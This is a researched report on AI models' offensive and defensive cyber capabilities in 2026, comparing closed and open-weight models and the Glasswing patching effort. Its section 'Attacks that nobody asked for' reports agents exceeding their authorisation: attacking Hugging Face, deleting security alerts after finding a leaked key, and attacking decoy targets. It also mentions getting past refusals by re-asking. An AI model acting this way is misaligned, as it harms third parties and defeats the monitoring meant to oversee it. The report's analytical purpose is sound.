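Warnings about future models often concern something that customers will have within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to customers on the day it first treated the model as High. Mythos Preview stayed restricted, but in the same month the public GPT-5.5 roughly matched it on AISI's puzzles and on the network called The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 was further behind at writing exploits, especially with standard defences on. By July, according to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones. They don't name the models, but the best success rates they give are 6 and 7 out of 10. The first equals the score of the newer Mythos Preview, so they may be counting a restricted model as publicly released.

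These comparisons use models with their filters off. For an attacker who can't get past the filters, the date when an open-weight model catches up matters more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag by matching each open model to an earlier closed model with similar performance and counting the months between their releases. AISI used its cyber ranges and 70 of its short tasks, with five attempts at each task. The last row of the table is a separate comparison, based on AISI's published averages of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 and 17 for Kimi K3.

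| Open-weight model | Closed model it resembles | Test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Short tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The Last Ones | 5 months |

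For most of 2025, the delay was 6 to 10 months. Four months after OpenAI put special safeguards around GPT-5.3-Codex, anyone could download a model that did about as well on AISI's short tasks (first row). DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

AISI's summary of "4 to 7 months" leaves out a less impressive result. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier, so its delay there was longer than seven months. But V4-Pro is much cheaper to run. A full 100-million-token attempt on the network cost an estimated $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for Opus 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, which would be worth it for easy targets but not for ones that V4-Pro can never finish.

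If the delay stayed the same, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of forecast. One good reason for caution is that researchers can measure a delay only after an open model has caught up, so the average leaves out any big jump that no open model has matched yet, however long that lead has lasted.

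In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, and the gap was wider at writing exploits. Kimi K3 was still ahead of GLM-5.2, which came out only a month earlier and averaged 11 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. As of 26 October, AISI had announced no cyber test of a later open-weight model, so we don't know whether one has matched Mythos Preview.

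Uren thinks the delay has already stopped mattering for ordinary crime. He argues that the low-skilled attacker who broke into 14 companies with Claude and Codex could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own computer. This is plausible because most of those break-ins used known flaws, but nobody has repeated them with Qwen. In Booz Allen's test, one version of Qwen 3.6 got into the network but no further, which only partly supports his claim. His argument is much weaker for hardened targets, where the exploits that separate Astra from Kimi K3 matter most.

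### Attacks that nobody asked for

The clearest case in 2026 of a very capable model attacking a real organisation happened during a test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while running the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The Decoder adds that Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and some help from open-weight models.

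AISI later disclosed that, during one of its own routine cyber tests, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5, the model involved, had attempted an attack through the software supply chain.

A milder sign came in February. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alarms that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key left in a log, got into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar things without success. OpenAI described this as "realistic but unintended tradecraft" and counted it as evidence of skill. It was also evidence that the model would attack the systems around a task when the task was difficult.

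Warnings before July were mostly about people misusing models. In September, OpenAI treated unauthorised action by the model itself as a second route to severe harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason for stronger safeguards during training.

We can't estimate from these incidents how often a customer's agent will attack a stranger, because the testers had told the agents to write exploits and set them very hard problems, with some or all of the usual safeguards off. OpenAI recreated those conditions with decoy targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests. OpenAI says that this result doesn't describe normal use, and that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It bases the second claim on its own retrospective tests.

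By default, Codex also runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off area with no network access, so an agent fixing a spreadsheet program normally can't reach another company's systems. But users can grant it network access or switch the sandbox off. A user who does both and asks for help with hacking has recreated much of the test, apart from OpenAI's monitoring.

In OpenAI's testing, Astra went after none of the decoys. In AISI's simulations, however, it attacked the supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differ, and OpenAI had designed its own around the Hugging Face attack, so Astra may have learned to avoid that particular mistake without becoming more cautious in general. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

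Even a very low rate of unauthorised attacks could matter, because the public runs far more agents than testers do. If one session in a million led to such an attack, a test of 1,000 sessions would almost certainly include none, while 100 million sessions would produce about 100.

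## Were the restricted models beyond what public models could do?

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published evidence that the model was far better at finding and exploiting flaws than any model on sale. Within days, a security company replied that small, cheap models could find some of the same flaws. Both claims can be true, because finding a flaw is only part of exploiting it.

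### What Anthropic claimed

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They ran it in Claude Code, cut off from the internet, and gave it a program's source code and a short request to find a security flaw. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies then examined one file each, starting with the highest-ranked, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

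Others used two of the flaws as test cases. The first was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. When FreeBSD's file server checks a login, it copies up to 400 bytes of the incoming message into a space with 96 free bytes. The extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which lets an attacker take over the machine. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found this flaw and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first request.

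The second flaw, in OpenBSD, was 27 years old and harder to see. OpenBSD keeps a list of the data it has sent that the other machine hasn't confirmed receiving. An attacker can send a number so far outside the expected range that a calculation overflows, and two conditions that should never both be true become true at once. OpenBSD then deletes the only entry in the list, tries to attach a new entry to it, and crashes. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

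Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test that Anthropic designed and ran on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, did so in two. But every attempt started from a crash that somebody had already found, and the test version of Firefox lacked the browser's sandbox and some other defences.

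In April, outsiders couldn't check most of the other claims. Anthropic said it had found thousands of serious flaws and was withholding the details because over 99% were still unpatched. For some flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that can later prove a document existed in April but not that its contents were correct. Human reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. In September, Help Net Security reported that no human had yet checked most of the flaws.

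Finding and exploiting a new flaw takes up to five steps: choosing where to look, spotting the flaw, confirming that it is real, writing a working exploit and, against well-defended software, chaining several flaws together. Most of the early replies to Anthropic tested only the second step.

### Spotting the flaw

The best-known reply is Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. Fort gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function and asked them to assess its security. All eight identified the flaw, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. On the OpenBSD flaw, one small open-weight model explained the whole problem, another explained part of it, and a third called the code safe.

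However, Fort had already isolated the relevant function. He told the models what it did and that the length of the copied data came from the network, and some prompts also hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. He acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve if they searched without this help.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much this help mattered. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file and eight attempts each to find the vulnerability. None fully explained either flaw. The results improved greatly when Semgrep supplied only the faulty function. For example, Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts with the whole file. When given only the function, it got most of the explanation right seven times and all of it once.

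For *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security, another company that sells flaw-finding software, used an open-source coding agent called opencode. It asked each model to divide a file into parts, then ran a separate agent on each part. The FreeBSD file had 42 parts, and the flaw was in part 30. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three attempts. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. Neither model fully identified the chosen flaws in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, or wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

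David and Gervais (2026), at University College London, ran a similar test with tighter limits in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three models the right files for six flaws, with up to 20 turns and 15 minutes for the search. GPT-5.5 found the target flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the model identifier in its methods section has a May 2025 date and seems to belong to the much older Opus 4. That result may be weak evidence about the Claude models of 2026.

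The table compares results on the flaws that several teams tested. In every row, the model received the right file.

| Test | Model | FreeBSD | OpenBSD | FFmpeg (video decoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file at once | Opus 4.6 | Main finding in 0 of 8; mentioned in 7 | 0 of 8 | — |
| Semgrep, whole file at once | GPT-5.4 | Partly explained in 2 of 8 | Main finding in 0 of 8; mentioned in 2 | — |
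| Vidoc Security, file in parts | Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Partial |
| Vidoc Security, file in parts | GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Partial |
| David and Gervais, short budget | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Opus 4.6, a public model, went from missing the OpenBSD flaw every time to finding it every time. Luck is very unlikely to explain the change, even with so few attempts. The two companies graded answers differently, but the improvement probably came mainly from dividing the file, which an attacker could also do with free software.

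These tests show that public models could spot some of the flaws Anthropic showcased when given the right file. They don't show how far those models were behind Mythos Preview, because none of the tests included it. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its thousand OpenBSD runs examined the right file, or how many of those missed the flaw. Mythos Preview might also have missed it if given the whole file eight times.

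### Choosing where to look

The replicators also did not make the models search a whole operating system. Anthropic's own account suggests public models can do this too. Carlini and colleagues say they found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, including in the Linux kernel. Fort reports that AISLE's system, which uses a range of models, has found more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025.

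Cost probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker either. Vidoc Security spent less than $30 per file, so a thousand files would cost under $30,000. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. A model that ranks the files well saves some of that money, but an attacker with enough money could examine every file. Nobody has published a comparison of how well Mythos Preview and the public models choose files.

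### Confirming the flaw

A search across a thousand files is useful only if someone can tell real flaws from false alarms. After a reader pointed out that one of AISLE's models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort ran the original and repaired versions through seven models. They reported the flaw in all 20 runs on the original code, but also in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, was right every time. The false alarms often depended on an attacker getting past the new check with a negative length, which the program can't store there.

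Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, and 10 of them have a real flaw. A model that flags all 10, along with 68% of the safe functions, would produce about 670 false alarms. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, because the 68% comes from repaired functions, which look almost the same as the faulty ones. But even a 5% rate would mean about 50 false alarms for 10 real flaws.

An agent that can run the program can check memory errors more reliably by using AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program uses memory it shouldn't. The agent can then discard any report that the tool doesn't confirm. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found with Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Public models seem able to confirm this kind of flaw reliably, so Mythos Preview has little room to improve on them.

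No such tool exists for most errors of logic, such as a login page that lets a user skip the password. XBOW, a company that sells automated break-in tests, had early access to Mythos Preview. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the model rejected false alarms better than many earlier models, but also rejected some real flaws and tended to exaggerate the practical importance of its findings. Ziegler gives no false-alarm rates, so the size of any advantage is unclear.

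### Writing a working exploit

The gap was much wider at the exploitation step. Fort asked his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible plans, but they had no tools and never had to make an exploit work. Anthropic's exploit had to fit more than 1,000 bytes of instructions into a much smaller space, which Mythos Preview managed by splitting the attack across several messages. None of Fort's models proposed this, although some suggested other workarounds. Vidoc Security didn't attempt the exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, another company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw, but only with human guidance.

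*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) compared nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with its normal defences on. The models received the source code and the patch, so they didn't have to find the flaws themselves. All nine ran in the same harness and had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. The benchmark measured how far each model got towards full control. V8's own sandbox is meant to confine an attacker who has corrupted the engine's memory. The table shows the number of flaws on which selected models reached each stage.

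| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran code of its choice | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |

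All of these models could often trigger a flaw, and the leading public ones could sometimes gain some control of V8's memory. But the leading public models almost never got past the sandbox, while Mythos Preview did so with about half of the flaws. Every model ran in the same harness, so these results are much better evidence of a difference between models than the flaw-spotting tests are.

The models had equal turns, but Mythos cost far more to run. All its attempts together cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. GPT-5.5 in Codex cost about $1,200 in total and fully exploited one flaw. The cost per success was therefore similar, but that comparison depends on a single success. Repeating the attempts might only have exploited the same flaw again, which wouldn't help an attacker who needed to exploit a particular, harder one.

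Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap in ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 produced about three quarters as many exploits as Mythos Preview with defences off and about half as many with them on. GPT-5.4, which was already public when Anthropic made its announcement in early April, produced only about a third as many as Mythos Preview with defences off and hardly any with them on. GPT-5.5 closed a good part of that gap when it came out later the same month.

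These figures are for models with their filters off. Since GPT-5.5 produced no exploits with its default filters on, the difference in access was larger than the difference in ability, at least for people who couldn't bypass the filters.

XBOW tested whether agents could find and exploit flaws in websites, and counted an attempt as successful only if the agent proved that its attack worked. In XBOW's own harness, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could also read the website's source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. When Ziegler compared models by estimated cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best choice, because a cheaper model could keep trying for longer on the same budget.

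### Chaining flaws together

Attackers often need more than one flaw to exploit modern software. For example, the Linux kernel randomises memory positions, so an attacker who can change memory still needs a second flaw that reveals where to make the change. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two to four flaws to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account. One of these exploits, which started from an already known flaw, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The researchers also describe a browser exploit that used four flaws.

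No independent test has compared public models with Mythos Preview at chaining flaws. GPT-5.5 roughly matched it on AISI's simulated networks, but experts had planted the flaws there, so that result doesn't settle the question. Anthropic also reported that, after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger over the internet but couldn't turn any of them into a working exploit. Public models may well be much worse at chaining, since a model that can't exploit one well-defended flaw is unlikely to combine several, but the only direct evidence comes from Anthropic.

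### A test where public models did better

Mythos Preview's lead on browsers and operating systems didn't extend to every kind of flaw. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reported results for a common flaw in web applications called an insecure direct object reference. An application with this flaw doesn't check whether a user has the right to see a record, so a customer who changes the number in a web address from 1001 to 1002 might see somebody else's invoice.

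Semgrep used four programs with 144 known flaws of this kind. In the table, precision is the share of a model's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of the known flaws it found.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight), best run | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% |
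| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% |

Mythos came 15th out of 17 on recall. But it was available only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models ran with Semgrep's prompt. Semgrep also graded Mythos with an AI judge and the other models with fixed matching rules. When Semgrep ran another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in three different harnesses, the best recall was 6.5 times the worst. That gap is larger than the one between Mythos and Opus 5, so the harness alone could explain Mythos's low position. The result is better evidence of how well the product available to Anthropic's customers performed than of what the model could do in a better harness.

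### The sceptics' conclusion

Fort concluded that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that the lasting advantage comes from the software and expertise that direct the search, check the results and get the flaws fixed. Vidoc Security agreed that the workflow matters more than access to a restricted model. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) went further, citing AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 and Mythos performed comparably.

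AISI's main tests don't support a claim that broad. They used puzzles and simulated networks, which are different from looking for unknown flaws in large, well-tested programs. Semgrep argued that recognising a flaw somebody else has found is much easier than discovering it. David and Gervais took a middle position, writing that the public evidence doesn't separate Mythos Preview's ability from the effects of Anthropic's search method and budget.

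The sceptics are probably right that public models could already find many serious flaws, and Anthropic said so when it urged defenders to start using Opus 4.6. Their argument is much less convincing for exploits against well-defended software, where Fort acknowledges that the best models may matter more. If cheap models can do most of what Anthropic described, restricting Mythos Preview protected less than it seemed to, and attackers were already getting more help from public agents than Anthropic implied in its announcement.

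Almost everyone in this dispute had something to sell. AISLE and Vidoc Security concluded that the system around the model matters most, and both sell such systems. Semgrep found that models do better when other software first selects the code to examine, and its products do this selection. XBOW tests live websites and found that access to the live website mattered more than access to the source code. These conclusions may all be correct, but each company chose a test close to its own business. Anthropic also gains when people believe its model is uniquely powerful. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists a price for the selected organisations of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, after an initial period of free credits.

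### What a fair comparison needs

The next table shows what each test supplied, and whether it ran Mythos Preview in the same harness as its competitors.

| Test | What the model received | Mythos in the same harness? | Were false alarms measured? | Working exploit required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | One function, with hints | Not tested | Yes, on repaired FreeBSD code | No |
| Vidoc Security | The right file, divided into parts | Not tested | No | No |
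| Semgrep, April | The right file or function | Not tested | Wrong answers only; no safe code | No |
| David and Gervais | The right file | Not tested | Wrong answers only; no safe code | No |
| Semgrep, August | Four programs | No | Yes | No |
| Ziegler, web test | A live website, sometimes with source code | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Lee and Brumley | A known flaw and its patch | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |

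Mythos Preview outperformed public models in both tests that ran them in the same harness, and both tests required a working exploit. Sceptics argued that the gap was small, but the tests they cited either left Mythos Preview out or ran it under different conditions. To find out whether the gap in spotting flaws is real, testers would need to give Mythos Preview and the public models the same files and hints, without internet access, because descriptions of the answers are now online.

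The test should also include repaired versions of the files and other code with no known flaws. Without them, a model that calls everything dangerous can get a perfect score. In David and Gervais's test, the models submitted 53 findings, of which 6 matched the target. At least one of the others was a real flaw from elsewhere in their set. A fair test would therefore have people check the unexpected findings instead of counting them all as mistakes.

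Budgets are harder to equalise. Giving each model the same number of turns favours an expensive model, while giving each the same amount of money lets a cheap model make many more attempts. Testers could report success at several levels of spending and include failed attempts in the cost. Anthropic's OpenBSD discovery came from a $50 run, but the full search cost $20,000, which is the amount an attacker would need to budget.

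A single harness may also suit one model better than another. In Lee and Brumley's test, when prompts urged the models to keep going, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox with 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so with 8 instead of 16. Testers can run every model in a shared harness to compare the models themselves, then run each in its best available harness to see what an attacker could do with it. Either comparison can still mislead with only three attempts per flaw, because three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate of only about 30%.

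## Do defenders gain as much from the same agents?

Anyone who writes or runs software can use the same agents to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them, so the overall harm that agents add also depends on how defenders use them. Defenders have some advantages because they often have the source code, can test it openly, and can fix a flaw without writing a full exploit. But they have to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one.

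### Finding, fixing and installing

To remove a flaw, somebody has to find it, somebody has to write and publish a fix, and every organisation that runs the software has to install the new version. Agents have sped up finding flaws more than the other two steps. Writing a fix still requires a person who knows the program well enough to tell whether the fix breaks something else. Installing the new version can mean testing it first and restarting machines that people are using.

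A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose an organisation takes 43 days to install a fix, the median in Verizon's data, and an attacker takes 7 days to turn the fix into an exploit. The organisation is exposed for 36 days. If an agent cuts the attacker's time to one day, the exposure grows to 42 days. Writing the fix faster doesn't shorten this exposure, because both periods start when the fix is published, so the organisation has to install it sooner.

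### Early tests favoured repair

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws in 25 real software systems. The software's owners had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for reports of these flaws. One flaw let a user delete another organisation's project because the program never checked who owned it. An agent fixed this by adding the missing ownership check to the line that deletes projects.

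The agents had to find flaws without hints, exploit flaws from a description, and fix flaws from a description. They had up to three attempts at each task. The table shows results for five of the eight agents.

| Agent | Found a flaw | Exploited a described flaw | Fixed a described flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
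| Codex with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

The products anyone could install were much better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The harness seems to explain a good deal of this, because o3 fixed 90% of the flaws when run in Codex but only 35% in the custom agent. Codex with o3 also refused 14.1% of the time on safety grounds, which may have lowered its exploit score. The test for a fix was fairly easy to pass, since it only required that the program keep working and that one known exploit fail. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some fixes may have left the flaw partly open or broken something they didn't check.

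In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest for automated systems that find and fix flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

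Those totals combine seven teams' results, so no single system did that well. According to CyberScoop, the systems patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C, the language of the Linux kernel and much other basic software.

### Flaws with no published answer

Published flaws are a weak test of repair because a model may have seen the real fix in training. Heldt, Turk and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026) by using five software environments that are not public. Four contain flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that still had no fix. The fifth is a protocol variant they built.

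In each environment, an attacking agent submits an exploit and a defending agent submits a repair. Each has three hours. A fixed program scores each submission from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A repair must leave the software working. The table gives the average scores for seven combinations of model and harness, with harnesses including Claude Code and Codex.

| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Ahead |
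|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 | Repair |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 | Repair |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 | Attack |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 | Attack |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 | Attack |

The size of the gap between exploit and repair scores means little, because half marks for an exploit and half marks for a repair measure different things. Scores of zero are more informative. In two of the five environments, none of the seven combinations earned any credit for a repair, although some made progress with the attack. Experts chose the five environments for their own convenience, so these results can't show how often this happens in ordinary software. In two further environments built around cryptography, repair scores were higher than exploit scores.

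The results also varied by model. Claude Code with Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. The two were about equally good at repair, so the second combination appears to favour defenders only because it was much worse at attack. That gives defenders little protection, since an attacker can choose a different model, such as the open-weight GLM-5.3, which scored 0.59 for attack.

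The same pattern appeared on a larger set of 209 published memory flaws, where Heldt and colleagues counted successes.

| Model and harness | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.5 was much better than the older GPT-5.3-Codex at attack but only slightly better at repair. This makes GPT-5.3-Codex look like the defender's model and GPT-5.5 like the attacker's, even though GPT-5.5 repaired more flaws. Both tests were lenient, however. An attack counted as successful if it reproduced the visible signs of the flaw, which is far easier than writing the kind of working exploit that ExploitGym required.

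### Repairs that fail later

A defender's repair must also withstand attacks that nobody tried at first. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 points in the defenders' work where the original exploit no longer worked and the researchers had tested at least one other. Another exploit succeeded at 92 of them, or 18%. Some of these repairs were unfinished, so the rate for final repairs could be lower.

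They also let attacker and defender take turns, with the attacker able to read the defender's changes. Defenders changed the code in 117 rounds, and attackers won 115 of those. An attacker also "wins" if the repair doesn't build or stops the software from working, so the 115 wins show that defenders rarely produced a complete repair, but not how often attackers defeated one that had worked. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In at least one of these, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original exploit, and the attacker then read the repair and later got around it.

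The agents were also poor judges of their own repairs. In the private environments, agents described 12 of the scored repairs as complete, but nine of those got less than full marks. More detailed instructions for reviewing the work made almost no difference, with eight of nine matched comparisons ending in a tie. Hints about where the flaw was raised repair scores in three of the five environments. An expert who knows the code can give such hints and catch a bad repair, but a company without such an expert may install the bad repair.

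### What Glasswing's partners fixed

The largest trial of AI-led defence so far is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

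Public models have also helped with this. Anthropic sells a scanning tool called Claude Security, and in its first three weeks customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Most were companies repairing their own code, so they could approve a fix as soon as they trusted it.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The next table covers flaws of all severities, with June figures from the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* and November figures from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

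| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Patched | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1,596 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Each unpatched report describes a flaw that its finder knows about and users can't yet fix.

Even the count of patches is in dispute. In November, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That would be about 4% of the flaws reported. VulnCheck's researcher, Garrity, had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity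 suspects that nobody reviews the ledger closely. Schneier had complained in June that outsiders had to take the company's data on trust (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

Of the roughly 2,300 flaws that maintainers had heard about by September, the ledger lists at most 217, or 9%, as fixed two months later. Comparing the fixes with larger totals makes the record look worse than it is. Infosecurity Magazine compares them with 37,966 findings, but that total probably counts what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, meaning every crash or suspected flaw before anybody has checked it. Comparing them with the whole ledger is also misleading, because Anthropic added more than 4,600 entries between September and November. Many maintainers had therefore had their reports for only a few weeks, and developers customarily get 90 days before the details become public.

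### The people who read the reports

Agents can write many patches, but somebody has to decide whether the report is right, whether it matters and whether the patch is safe. On his Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack concludes from the early figures that language models aren't writing patches that work, as they should be if they can be trusted to develop software. BountyBench and the DARPA final suggest that this conclusion is too strong.

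Handling a scanner's reports can take a lot of work, as the experience of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by curl's lead developer, Stenberg, describes a November email from Anthropic's automated scanner that reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and in the remaining case the scanner's suggested change would have created the flaw it warned about. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote.

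By his standards these were good reports, since 41 of the 45 pointed to something real. Earlier reports had been worse, and curl stopped paying rewards in January because so many were poor. The problem now is volume. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a cryptography library, rose from about nine a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

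If several researchers find the same flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker with the same tools can probably find it too, so keeping it secret until a fix is ready offers less protection than it used to.

The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) says the break did the team good and that he knew of no harm from it, but adds that it was too early to be sure. In October, the maintainers released a version early to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious.

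OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel that month gives a rough idea of how quickly flaws can be found and how quickly they get fixed. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that an unreleased model produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million. Each exploit gives an ordinary account full control of the machine. During the ten days of the scan, other contributors patched just over 100 flaws of the same kind. OpenAI is reporting its findings and sending patches to the kernel's developers, who still have to review them.

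Companies and governments have started to pay for more reviewers. IBM and Red Hat announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers, and the US government began a programme called Gold Eagle to collect reports and coordinate patches. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

### How long fixes take to reach users

A fix in a project's source code protects users only once it reaches their machines. In October, kernel developers fixed a flaw that let an attacker take over some Linux servers from the internet without a login. An Anthropic researcher had reported the flaw, and Claude had written a working exploit. The four-line fix was ready in the middle of the month, but Hackaday reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most common versions of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October.

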